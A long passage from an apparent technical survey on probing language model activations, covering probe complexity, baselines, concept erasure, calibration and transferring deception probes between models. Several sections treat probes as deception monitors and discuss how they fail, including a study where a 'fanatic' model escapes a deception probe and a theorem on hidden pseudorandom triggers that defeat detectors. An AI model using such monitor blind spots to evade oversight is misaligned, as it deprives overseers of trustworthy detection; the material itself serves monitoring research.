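Here is a made-up example with 300 labels and three blocks:

| Labels | Linear probe | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| 1–75 | 75 × 1.0 = 75 bits | 75 × 1.0 = 75 bits |
| 76–150 | 75 × 0.6 = 45 bits | 75 × 1.0 = 75 bits |
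| 151–300 | 150 × 0.4 = 60 bits | 150 × 0.4 = 60 bits |
| Total | 180 bits | 210 bits |

The two probes predict the last block equally well, so a comparison after 150 labels would show no difference. The MLP has the longer code because it learned nothing useful from the first 75 labels. If the MLP had reached 0.1 bits per label in the last block, its total would have been 165 bits, which would have justified its extra capacity.

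Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a two-layer MLP. On ELMo's input layer, which gives each word a vector without any context, the MLP was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so selectivity would be negative. But the random tags took 302 kilobits to encode and the real ones only 173, because the probe could generalise from real tags long before it had seen every word. Across ten MLPs of different sizes and depths, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

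They also tried a variational code, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. Training with this code removes units that take more bits to describe than they save. On ELMo's first layer, an MLP that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. The two codes agreed closely, so tasks that need fewer labels also seem to need smaller probes.

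Code length is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on the block sizes, the order of the labels and the training recipe. Block sizes and label order matter more with 300 labels than with a million, so a team should average over several random orders. A badly regularised linear probe can have a longer code than a well-regularised MLP, but that difference is weak evidence of how the model stores the information.

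Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, point out that the total also grows without limit as labels are added, and propose to measure the information after N labels instead:

I_N(R → T) = H_N(T) − H_N(T | R)

The first term is the average loss when predicting new labels without the activation, after learning from N examples, and the second is the same loss with the activation. For large N, the difference between them approaches the mutual information if the family of probes contains the true relation, and the usable information if it does not. So the earlier dispute was partly about how many labels to assume are available.

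The measure can also be negative. If a probe trained on 20 labels makes confident mistakes and needs 1.3 bits per label, while the base rate alone needs 1 bit, the activations provide −0.3 bits. Pimentel and Cotterell found negative values for BERT and similar models when they had few labels for a grammatical task in English, while the simpler fastText vectors already helped. The probes were overfitting activations with many coordinates. For a team with few labels, the whole curve of I_N is more informative than any single score.

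### Plotting accuracy against complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, doubt that one number is enough to judge a probe. Judging by accuracy alone reduces probing to building the best tagger, and if only simplicity counts, the best input is a vector that identifies just the word, because a dictionary lookup already gets 86% of English parts of speech right. They therefore train many probes and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The area under the curve of these optimal probes summarises how well a set of activations does across all levels of complexity.

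On part-of-speech labelling, simple probes did about as well as complex ones, and BERT often did no better than fastText, because the task was too easy to show a difference. On full grammatical parsing in English, a harder task, the area was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText. A safety team could also test its probes on too easy a task if particular words in its dataset reveal which replies are deceptive.

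The result depends on the measure of complexity. *Pareto Probing* uses the size or rank of a linear probe's weight matrix, or a probe's training accuracy on shuffled labels. Shuffled-label accuracy allows comparisons between linear probes and MLPs, but it fails on small samples. An unpenalised linear probe can memorise any 300 labels, so it would count as complex as the largest MLP. The paper also criticises description length as a measure, because a researcher can choose the prior over weights to favour a particular probe.

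### Othello-GPT

Othello is a board game in which each move places a disc and flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million random games to predict the next legal move. Each game was just a list of squares, and the model never saw a board. It ended up choosing an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. These were the lowest error rates over all layers:

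| Probe | Trained model | Same model with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| MLP | 1.7% | 25.4% |

The untrained model, with its random weights, serves as a control. If the MLP had been reconstructing the board from the list of moves by itself, it should also have done well on the untrained model, but there it hardly beat the linear probe. This is good evidence that training had put the board into the activations, though it is not conclusive, because random layers may scramble the moves in a way that is harder to undo. The evidence came from a nonlinear probe with no special limit on its capacity. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

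Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels instead of the probe, marking each disc as the current player's ("mine") or the opponent's ("yours"). On the same model, linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy, slightly above the 98.7% that MLPs reached with black and white labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes for "mine" and "yours" also succeeded on a separately trained model, even one with a single layer.

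As in the mismatch example, a disc's colour depends on a combination, in this case of its owner and whose turn it is, that an MLP can compute but a linear probe can't. The MLP's success correctly showed that the board was represented, but was misleading about how it was encoded. The linear probe's failure was misleading in a different way, because it ruled out only a linear code for colour.

Someone had to guess the right variable to resolve this. Probe capacity did not resolve it, and a better measure of complexity would not either. A team whose linear deception probe fails can also try a different variable without collecting new labels. For yes-or-no questions, the visible answer u and the label "lie" or "honest" together determine the stored answer v. The team can train a linear probe to predict v from all 300 examples and flag replies where the prediction differs from u. Training an MLP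 to detect the mismatch directly would probably take far more labels. Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million games available, and even their linear probes needed about 100,000 training samples to converge.

### A baseline from the text

Limiting the probe doesn't help if the text already gives the label away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to compare every probe with a floor, which is the score that simple features of the input can achieve, and a ceiling, which is the best possible score from the full input. The useful figure is the share of the gap that the probe closes:

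U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In Othello, the moves determine the board, so the ceiling on accuracy is 1. Predicting each disc's colour from who placed it, ignoring all flips, gives a floor of 0.80. The linear probe for black and white scored 0.74, so U is −0.3, and a probe could reach that accuracy even if the model had not tracked flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" closed 92% of the gap between a similar floor and the ceiling.

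Some published safety-relevant results look weaker by this standard. Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Garg found that a classifier using only short word sequences from the conversation reached 0.92 to 0.98. The model may still represent these attributes, but we can't conclude that from the probes' accuracy. Marks and Tegmark's truth probes held up better. After training on number comparisons, they reached 0.97 on Spanish–English translations, while the text classifier was at chance (0.49).

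### Matching the standard to the claim

A probe used as an alarm needs to be accurate at the threshold the team will use, on new data from scenarios absent from training. If an MLP catches more deception than a linear probe under those conditions, it doesn't matter that the MLP did part of the computation itself. It's also not a problem if a text classifier does equally well, since the team can use it instead or combine the two.

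An auditor who claims that a model represents deception should limit the probe, and should choose the limit before seeing the results. For example, the auditor might report that a linear probe trained on 300 labels has an AUROC of 0.93 at one layer, compared with 0.70 for the same probe on an untrained copy of the model and 0.72 for a classifier that uses only the words. An MLP's success can support the weaker claim that the activations contain information from which deception can be computed. None of these results shows that the model uses the information. Representation maps need limits for the same reason.

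If a developer claims that training has removed dangerous knowledge from a model, an auditor should test the claim with the best available probe, as Pimentel and colleagues advise. A failed linear probe is poor evidence that the knowledge is gone, as the first Othello experiments showed. A failed MLP is also poor evidence if it had only 300 labels to learn from. The auditor should therefore check whether the same MLP, trained on the same number of labels, can find comparable knowledge that the model is known to have.

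## Inspecting a readout before relying on it

Accuracy tests only compare a readout's scores with labels. A reviewer may also want to know what produced a particular score, for example why a deception probe flagged an honest answer. This is much easier to find out with a linear readout than with a neural one, but a linear readout's weights are easy to misread.

### Splitting a linear score into parts

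The gap between an answer's score and the score of the average activation x̄ splits exactly into one contribution per coordinate:

s(x) − s(x̄) = Σᵢ wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)

Single coordinates rarely mean anything, so a list of 4,096 contributions is not very informative. Splitting the score by layer is more useful. The residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier attention and MLP layers, so the score is w·(embedding), plus w·(layer output) for each of those layers, plus the constant b. If the flagged answer scored 3.0 above average and one attention layer contributed 2.6 of that, the reviewer can look at what that layer copied from earlier tokens.

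A reviewer can also compare w with a known direction v, such as one for following instructions, which misled most of the probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size, so a cosine of 0.3 is very unlikely to be chance. But the cosine ignores how the activations vary. The correlation between the two scores takes this into account:

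corr = wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw · vᵀΣv)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The cosine can be large when the correlation is zero.

### Large weights without a signal

Neuroscientists met this problem when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings and read the weights as a map of where the brain processes something. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show why this fails with an example of two measurement channels:

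x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

Here s is the signal and d is a disturbance, such as a heartbeat. The best weights are (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ = s. The weights are equally large, even though x₂ contains no information about the signal. Marks and Tegmark's example of deception and formality has the same geometry, with deception as s and formality as d.

Suppose s is +1 for deceptive answers and −1 for honest ones, and d has a standard deviation of 3. Then x₁ alone has an AUROC of 0.68, x₂ alone has 0.50, and their difference separates the classes perfectly. The probe's score has zero correlation with formality, because the weight on x₂ removes it. A reviewer might still conclude that the probe relies on formality, because the cosine between the probe's weights and the x₂ axis is −0.71.

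Deleting x₂ does not reveal the mistake, because the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.68, which makes x₂ look like an important source of information. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) criticises deletion tests for this reason. It adds that forcing most weights to zero does not guarantee that the remaining ones mark a signal.

Haufe and colleagues correct the problem by converting the weights into a pattern, which describes how each coordinate changes with the score:

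a = Σw / Var(w·x)

In the example, Σ has rows (10, 9) and (9, 9), so Σw = (1, 0) and the pattern correctly leaves out x₂. For a least-squares probe, the pattern is proportional to the difference between the class means. The weights of a difference-of-means probe are therefore already a pattern, so an auditor has a reason to look at them even if another linear probe is more accurate. A pattern still doesn't separate deception from things that accompany it. If deceptive answers were also more formal in the training data, formality would appear in the pattern.

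### What a reviewer can see in a neural readout

For any single activation, each hidden unit of a ReLU network is either on or off, so the MLP's score is linear with the weights

w(x) = Σ aᵢwᵢ, summed over the units that are on

These weights explain that one score exactly, but may not apply to other answers. In the mismatch example, the network's local weights on the given answer u and the stored answer v are (1, −1) for one kind of lie and (−1, 1) for the other. Their average over both kinds is zero, even though the score depends on both u and v.

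An attention probe's score is exactly the sum of one contribution per token. However, changing one token changes the weights of all the others, so a token's contribution doesn't show what the score would be without it.

General methods for explaining neural networks, such as gradients, SHAP and LIME, also have the two-channel problem. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues list them among many methods that can assign importance to inputs unrelated to the target. For a linear model, the gradient is w itself. Researchers have extended the pattern method to nonlinear models, with some success on benchmarks, but a linear readout needs only one correction for all its scores.

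Polynomial probes such as Oldfield and colleagues' fall between the two. In the mismatch example, their squared term expands to

(u − v)² = u² + v² − 2uv

Since u² and v² are always 1, only −2uv varies, and it expresses the mismatch rule for every input. A reviewer can read the rule from that one term, but not from the MLP's local weights. Reading a rule is much harder with 64 squared terms over thousands of coordinates, and terms of degree five involve combinations of five coordinates. As in the two-channel problem, a product can have a large weight just because it cancels noise in another product.

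### Erasing a concept

A reviewer who suspects that a deception probe depends on formality can remove formality from the activations, retrain the probe and see whether it still works. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this with a guarantee, which relies on the fact that no linear readout can predict a label better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. "Better" here means a lower expected loss, for any convex loss such as the logistic loss.

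If all the classes have the same mean activation and the loss is convex, a linear readout can't have a lower average loss than a constant score. Convexity implies that the readout's average loss on each class is at least its loss at the class's mean activation. Since the classes share that mean, the readout's score there is the same for all of them, and a constant equal to that score would do at least as well.

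For two classes whose means differ by δ, the LEACE formula becomes

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − x̄)] / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

The term in square brackets measures the concept using the weights of linear discriminant analysis, and the formula subtracts the result along the difference of means. Of all edits of the form Px + c that make the means equal, this one changes the activations least in mean squared distance.

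In the two-channel example, LEACE turns (s + d, d) into (d, d), which removes the signal and nothing else. Projecting out the probe's direction (1, −1) instead leaves d + s/2 in both coordinates, and a new linear probe could still reach an AUROC of 0.59. Projecting out the difference of means removes the signal but sets x₁ to zero, a change ten times as large as LEACE's in mean squared distance. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that projecting out a steering direction is equivalent to LEACE when the activations have zero mean and unit covariance, which is rarely true of real activations.

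The guarantee does not cover nonlinear readouts. In the mismatch example, lies and honest replies already have the same mean, so LEACE changes nothing and an MLP still separates them perfectly. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear readout without damaging the activations is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

The guarantee also holds only on the data used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that on new data, the squared difference left between the class means grows with the ratio of coordinates to training examples. With 300 labels and 4,096 coordinates, a team should expect some of the concept to remain. Even on the fitting data, a linear score can still have an AUROC other than 0.5, because AUROC measures ranking and two classes with equal means can have differently shaped distributions.

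Erasure can also leave a concept readable within subgroups. In a chest X-ray study by He and colleagues, 88% of patients with a chest tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. After LEACE had erased the presence of a tube, they could still detect it among patients with the same diagnosis. LEACE makes the average score equal for patients with and without a tube. If a linear score still separates the two diagnoses by the same gap in both groups, patients with a tube must therefore score 0.77 of that gap lower than other patients with the same diagnosis. A team that erases fictional tone from data where most lies are fiction would create the same problem. The paper's remedy is to equalise the means for patients with and without a tube within each diagnosis. The team would equalise the means for fictional and non-fictional text within the deceptive answers and within the honest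 ones.

### Whether the model uses the direction

*Representation Without Control* (2026) notes that a linearly readable direction may have no causal connection to the model's outputs. Researchers test for such a connection by adding the direction to the activations, or removing it from them, while the model runs.

Adding a large multiple of a direction may make the model refuse a request even if the model does not normally use that direction to refuse. If removing the direction stops refusals, the model probably did depend on it, provided that the removal did not damage something else. If refusals continue after the removal, the result is less conclusive, because later layers may recover the information from other directions.

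The effect of an intervention also depends on which vector the team adds or removes. In the two-channel example, the weights (1, −1) detect deception perfectly, but adding them to an activation also lowers x₂, the formality coordinate. Adding the pattern (1, 0) changes only deception. If formality differs between the training classes, removing a difference-of-means probe's direction may mostly remove formality and leave deception in place.

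In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information about various properties of words from the language model BERT to test whether it uses them when predicting words. For each property, they trained a linear probe, projected out the directions it found, and repeated this with new probes until one did no better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how accurately BERT could still predict words, and compared this with its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. Before any removal, its accuracy was about 94%.

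| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Probes could detect the start of a phrase fairly well, but removing that information did no harm. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage that removal caused, though six properties are too few to establish much. The last row is weak evidence about grammar, because BERT's activations have only 768 coordinates and removing 738 random directions was nearly as damaging. The phrase result also depends on the setting. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing information about where phrases end lowered its accuracy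 from 57.7% to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% after removing random directions.

LEACE makes this test more precise. Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment with 18 tags and needed to remove only 17 dimensions, while the earlier method removed 360. The earlier method did the most damage at layer 6, but LEACE did little before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. Some of the damage attributed to losing part-of-speech information therefore probably came from losing hundreds of other directions.

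In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a linear truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the probe's direction into features, then ranked the features twice, once by alignment with the probe and once by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that were on both lists changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 that were only on the probe's list and 1% for 16 random ones.

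The larger effect of the shared features is unsurprising, because the selection already favoured features that influence the answer. The gap was also smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%, when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. The clearer result is that removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's score about five times as much as removing the shared ones, but changed fewer answers. A feature's contribution to a probe's score is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the model.

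A monitor can work well without passing any of these tests, because a by-product of deception can be as reliable a sign of it as a cause. The tests matter if a team wants to suppress a behaviour by editing activations, or to claim that the model uses what the probe detects.

### Whether a score is a probability

Logistic regression and most neural probes output a number between 0 and 1, but that number may not be a reliable probability. If a deception probe is calibrated, about 90% of the answers it scores at 0.9 are deceptive. AUROC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so squaring every score would leave it unchanged.

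Small samples tend to make probes overconfident. In the earlier example with two Gaussian classes, suppose a team has 200 labels and 4,096 coordinates, and calculates each answer's log odds of deception as if the estimated class means were exact. The correct log odds are smaller by a factor of about

s² / (s² + 4d/n) = 4 / (4 + 82) ≈ 0.05

where s is again the true distance between the class means, d the number of coordinates and n the number of labels. An answer that the probe rates as 99.3% likely to be deceptive has a true probability of only about 56%. The probe would rate most answers above 99% or below 1%, despite an AUROC of only 0.62.

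A common remedy, called Platt scaling, takes the raw score s(x) from a trained readout and fits two numbers on held-out labels:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A·s(x) + B)))

In this example, A would be about 0.05. The method works for both linear and neural readouts and needs far fewer labels than training the readout did. The labels must be held out, because a probe that has memorised its training set looks perfectly calibrated on that set. Checking the result takes more labels, since among 50 answers scored near 0.9, the observed share of deceptive ones has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

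The probabilities also depend on how common deception is. A probe trained on equal numbers of deceptive and honest answers assumes even odds. If only one live answer in 10,000 is deceptive, the team should subtract log(9,999), about 9.2, from the log odds, which turns a score of 0.99 into a probability of about 1%. This correction assumes that activations within each class look the same as they did in training. That assumption often fails under distribution shift, as it did across writing styles in the medical study. A team should recalibrate on recent traffic, or at least reset the threshold using ordinary answers from it.

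### When the model has no conflict to detect

Even a well-calibrated deception probe may miss a model that does harm without representing it as wrong. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) argues that these probes detect the conflict in a "liar" between what the model represents as right and what it does. A "fanatic" treats its harmful behaviour as good, so there is no conflict to detect.

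Haralambiev tested this on two versions of Mistral 7B, a liar and a fanatic, that both gave hostile answers to questions about losing weight. In layers 16 to 21, a difference-of-means probe for deceptive intent flagged the liar 96% of the time and the fanatic 21%. It also flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time, so it was not a good detector at those layers. Every detection rate for a single layer is a multiple of 25%, which suggests there were very few test questions.

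On a second probe's scale, where 0 was the average of the deceptive reference answers and 1 the average of the honest ones, the liar scored 0.25, the original model about 0.55 and the fanatic 10.05. The paper counts the fanatic as undetected because its score is on the honest side. But that score is far outside the normal range, and a monitor that flagged extreme scores in both directions would have caught it. Such a rule is a very simple nonlinear readout, so this experiment doesn't show that more expressive readouts are useless.

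The paper's case against neural probes relies on a worst-case theorem. The theorem uses a pseudorandom function, which has a secret key and whose outputs no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random ones without that key. Suppose a model misbehaves on exactly the inputs where such a function outputs 1. If a detector could learn from examples to predict misbehaviour on new inputs with better than 50% accuracy, it could also distinguish the function from a random one, because no detector can predict new random bits that well. That would contradict the standard cryptographic assumption that pseudorandom functions exist.

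A large enough MLP could represent the function with the right weights, but no efficient training method could find those weights from a feasible number of examples. The MLP might memorise its training set and still perform at chance on new inputs. Haralambiev concludes that the barrier in this worst case is generalisation, not expressiveness, so replacing a linear probe with a neural one does not help.

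The theorem supports a narrower claim than this conclusion. The trigger in the experiment was a question about weight, which a keyword filter could recognise, and the paper says that nonlinear probes may succeed where linear ones fail if the trigger is simpler than a pseudorandom function. The proof also applies only to detectors limited to the model's inputs and outputs. A probe reads activations, which the model computes using the key. If the model computes whether to misbehave and represents the result along one direction, even a linear probe can read it. Extending the theorem to activations requires assuming that the network hides this computation from anyone who inspects it, which the paper leaves as a conjecture.

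This result gives reason to doubt that a sufficiently large probe will catch everything, but it doesn't justify choosing a linear one, because both linear and neural readouts can fail against deliberate evasion.

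## Choosing a map between two representations

To transfer a deception probe from last year's model to a new one, a team needs a representation map between the two models' activations. Choosing a linear form is much less cautious for this map than for a probe, because a linear probe on 4,096 coordinates has about 4,000 weights, while a full linear map between two spaces of that size has 16.8 million.

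### Four kinds of map

For two spaces with 4,096 coordinates each, the main options have these sizes, ignoring offsets:

| Map | What it can do | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation: y = Wx, with WᵀW = I | Turn or reflect the space, keeping all lengths and angles | 8.4 million |
| Rank-50 linear: y = PQx | Read 50 directions, stretch and combine them, discard the rest | 0.4 million |
| Full affine: y = Mx + b | Form any weighted sums, plus an offset | 16.8 million |
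| MLP with 4,096 hidden units | Also form combinations such as the mismatch rule | 33.6 million |

Fitting such a map takes no labels. The team runs both models on the same ordinary texts, and every text gives a pair of activations. The 16.8 million weights also split into 4,096 separate regressions, one per output coordinate, which all use the same texts. So the number of texts should be compared with 4,096, and not with 16.8 million. With fewer texts than that, a linear map can fit every pair exactly, and with about as many, its variance peaks as described earlier. Most studies therefore add a ridge penalty and minimise

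Σ‖y − Mx‖² + λ‖M‖²

which has the solution M = YXᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹, where the columns of X and Y are the paired activations.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a reason to expect an affine map to work. A language model's last step multiplies its final activation h by a matrix Λ to get a score for every next token. If a second model with matrix Λ′ and activation h′ gives the same scores on every input, then Λ′h′ = Λh. If Λ′ also has full rank, solving for h′ gives a linear function of h. Real models agree only roughly. The argument also covers only the last layer, while most probes read a middle one.

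### Procrustes in two dimensions

Finding the best rotation is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. Because a rotation W leaves lengths alone, minimising Σ‖Waᵢ − bᵢ‖² is the same as maximising Σ bᵢ·Waᵢ. One computes C = Σ aᵢbᵢᵀ, takes its singular value decomposition C = UΣVᵀ, and sets

W = VUᵀ

Suppose two texts have the activations a₁ = (2, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1) in the old model, and b₁ = (0, 6) and b₂ = (−1, 0) in the new one. Then C has rows (0, 12) and (−1, 0), and its singular values are 12 and 1. U is the identity, so W equals V, a quarter turn with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). W sends a₂ exactly to b₂, but sends a₁ to (0, 2), which has the right direction but a third of the right length. The linear map M with rows (0, −1) and (3, 0) fits both pairs exactly. Procrustes leaves out the stretch because it drops the singular values.

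The stretch also means that a team should map steering directions and probe weights differently. A steering direction, which is added to an activation to change the model's behaviour, is a difference between activations, so M maps it directly. A probe must give the same score after the mapping as before, so its new weights are w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw. In the example, the steering direction (1, 1) becomes (−1, 3), while the probe weights (1, 1) become (−1, 1/3). The cosine between the two results is 0.6, whereas under a rotation they would be identical.

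### Carrying a probe to another model

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tested both rules on models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with ridge maps fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the new model's own probes. For example, if the new model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.90, a transferred probe that kept 85% would have an AUROC of 0.84. In 11 of 12 cases, steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect than probes kept of their performance, although nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers fixed in advance.

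Transferring a single linear probe does not require the large map. The team can instead fit a linear readout of the new model, with about 4,000 weights, to the old probe's scores on the same texts. With the same ridge penalty, this readout gives exactly the same scores as translating each new activation and applying the old probe, because ridge regression is linear in its targets. The old probe can label as much text as the team likes, but those labels include its mistakes.

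Lee and Kondor moved 11 probes from Qwen-2.5-7B to Mistral-7B without using any labels on Mistral. These are the AUROCs for five of the concepts, with a model that has random weights as a control:

| Concept | Qwen | Mistral | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
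| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

On toxicity and sentiment, the transferred probes matched or beat probes trained from scratch on 500 labels from the new model. The jailbreaking probe lost most of its usefulness after transfer, so a team needs some labelled examples from the new model to check each probe it transfers.

The map has low rank because it keeps only the directions that the 11 probes read. In a synthetic test with 56 irrelevant dimensions, keeping the directions that the probes read gave a balanced accuracy of 0.99, while keeping those with the most variance gave 0.57.

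In another test, Lee and Kondor left some concepts out of the set of probes that defined the map. A full linear map successfully transferred a probe for privacy violations to Mistral, with an AUROC of 0.929 on real labels, while the low-rank map reached only 0.677. Lee and Kondor count this in favour of the low-rank map because it fails visibly on concepts that the set does not cover, whereas the full map provides no way to tell which transfers to trust. The coverage check, which measures how much of a probe's direction lies within the span of the others, is probably the more useful part of their method, and a team could run it and still use the full map. For toxicity and sentiment, which were in the set, the two maps gave identical results, as expected from the argument about ridge regression.

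### Whether a rotation is enough

A rotation is the natural choice if two models arrange the same concepts at the same angles. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. It fits the rotation on one set of concepts, then uses that rotation to steer other models towards concepts left out of the fit. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) found a weaker correspondence. Before alignment, truthfulness scores from Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B had a correlation of 0.10. Procrustes alignment raised the correlation to 0.31, which is still lower than for models from the same family.

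A team can also skip fitting a map and describe each activation by its angles to a set of anchor examples, as *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* does. Rotating the representation space doesn't change these angles. In tests on safety questions, probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B averaged an AUROC of 0.639 with raw coordinates and 0.843 with 300 anchors.

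If the new model descends from the old one, the team should first try the old probe unchanged. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested this on models distilled from Qwen and Llama base models, and the probes still worked although the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated. A moderate rotation reduces performance only slightly. In the earlier Gaussian example with class means 2 apart, a 30-degree rotation lowers the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.89.

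### Testing a map by running the model through it

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used a more demanding test. They ran the first layers of one model, mapped the activations into a larger model of the same family, and ran the larger model's remaining layers on the result. They trained affine maps in both directions together, with a penalty when mapping an activation to the other model and back did not recover the original.

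When the map went from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, the combined model had a next-token loss of 3.08, compared with 3.07 for GPT-2 small alone and 2.77 for GPT-2 medium alone. The map lost almost nothing, but it couldn't supply what the small model had never computed. Mapping from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to the 9-billion one gave a loss of 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36). Steering vectors for the language of the reply transferred well between these two models for some languages and poorly for others, so a good average is weak evidence that the one direction a team cares about will transfer.

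Several other groups have moved steering vectors from small models to large ones. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits the map on the vectors that two models use to score each token, and uses it to move directions from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models to the 8-billion one. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) applies the whole affine map, including the offset, to the steering vector. This is questionable, because the offset cancels in any difference between two activations, and adding it shifts every steering vector by the same amount in the same direction. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) moves a safety direction between image generators with a map fitted only on harmless prompts, so the method needs unsafe examples for only one of the models.

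### Reading the middle layers of one model

The two spaces can also belong to the same model. The "logit lens" applies the model's final scoring matrix directly to an activation from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. This shows which token the model would predict at that point, but only if the middle layer uses the same coordinates as the last one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the logit lens unreliable. On one example text, it gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21.

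The tuned lens adds an affine map for each layer,

ĥ = h + Wh + b

and trains W and b so that the predictions from ĥ match the model's final predictions. Its predictions were much closer to the final ones, and *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) later extended the method to recurrent language models. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates, the maps have 537 million weights in total. What keeps them in check is a prior. W starts at zero, and weight decay pulls it back there, so each map stays close to leaving the activation as it is.

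A nonlinear map would probably match the final predictions even better, but like a flexible probe, it might do so by performing the remaining layers' computation itself. The affine map doesn't always help. *LatentLens* (2026) trained it on the image tokens of four vision-language models, using more than a million tokens for each. The map raised the share of interpretable tokens by 1.8 percentage points over the logit lens on one model, but did worse than the logit lens on the other three.

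### Translating without paired texts

The problem is hardest when there are no pairs. An attacker might steal a database of text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole texts, without knowing which model produced them. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that the attacker can still translate them into a known model's space. Its system, vec2vec, uses MLPs to map both kinds of embedding into a shared space and back. Other networks are trained to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and further penalties apply when a round trip doesn't return to its starting point or a translation changes the similarities between texts. The closest of 8,192 candidates to a translated embedding was the right one 82–100% of the time, depending on the pair of models.

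*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) matched or beat nearly all of these results with a linear map. The method groups each model's embeddings into 20 clusters and matches the clusters by their pattern of mutual similarities. It repeats this 30 times, uses the matched clusters as anchors to form rough pairs of embeddings, and solves the Procrustes problem on those pairs. It then improves the map by repeatedly re-pairing the embeddings and solving again. Accuracy was 96–100% on the same pairs of models. The method needed 60,000 texts and under ten minutes on a CPU, whereas vec2vec used 2 million texts and took one to seven days on a GPU. Vec2vec's neural networks had helped to find a correspondence that was close to a rotation.

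Like other neural networks, a neural translator also tends to do worse on data unlike its training data. Jha and colleagues trained theirs on search questions and Wikipedia answers. For one pair of models, the share of correct matches fell from 84% on similar text to 1% on medical records.

Some cases require a nonlinear map. If one model's layer holds u and v from the mismatch example, and the other model's layer holds only their product, no linear map can produce the product from u and v, though a linear map from a later layer of the first model might.

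### Matching a network to an algorithm

An auditor may want to show that a network follows a particular algorithm, for example that it first works out whether its answer is true and then decides what to say. Causal abstraction tests such a claim by swapping part of the network's activations between two runs. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, applies a map φ to the activations, and picks the mapped coordinates that supposedly hold one variable of the algorithm. The researcher then replaces those coordinates in the first run with their values from the second, applies the inverse of φ, and lets the network finish. The swap succeeds if the output changes exactly as the algorithm's would. The success rate over many pairs of inputs is the interchange intervention accuracy. The standard method, distributed alignment search, restricts φ to rotations and trains it to maximise this accuracy.

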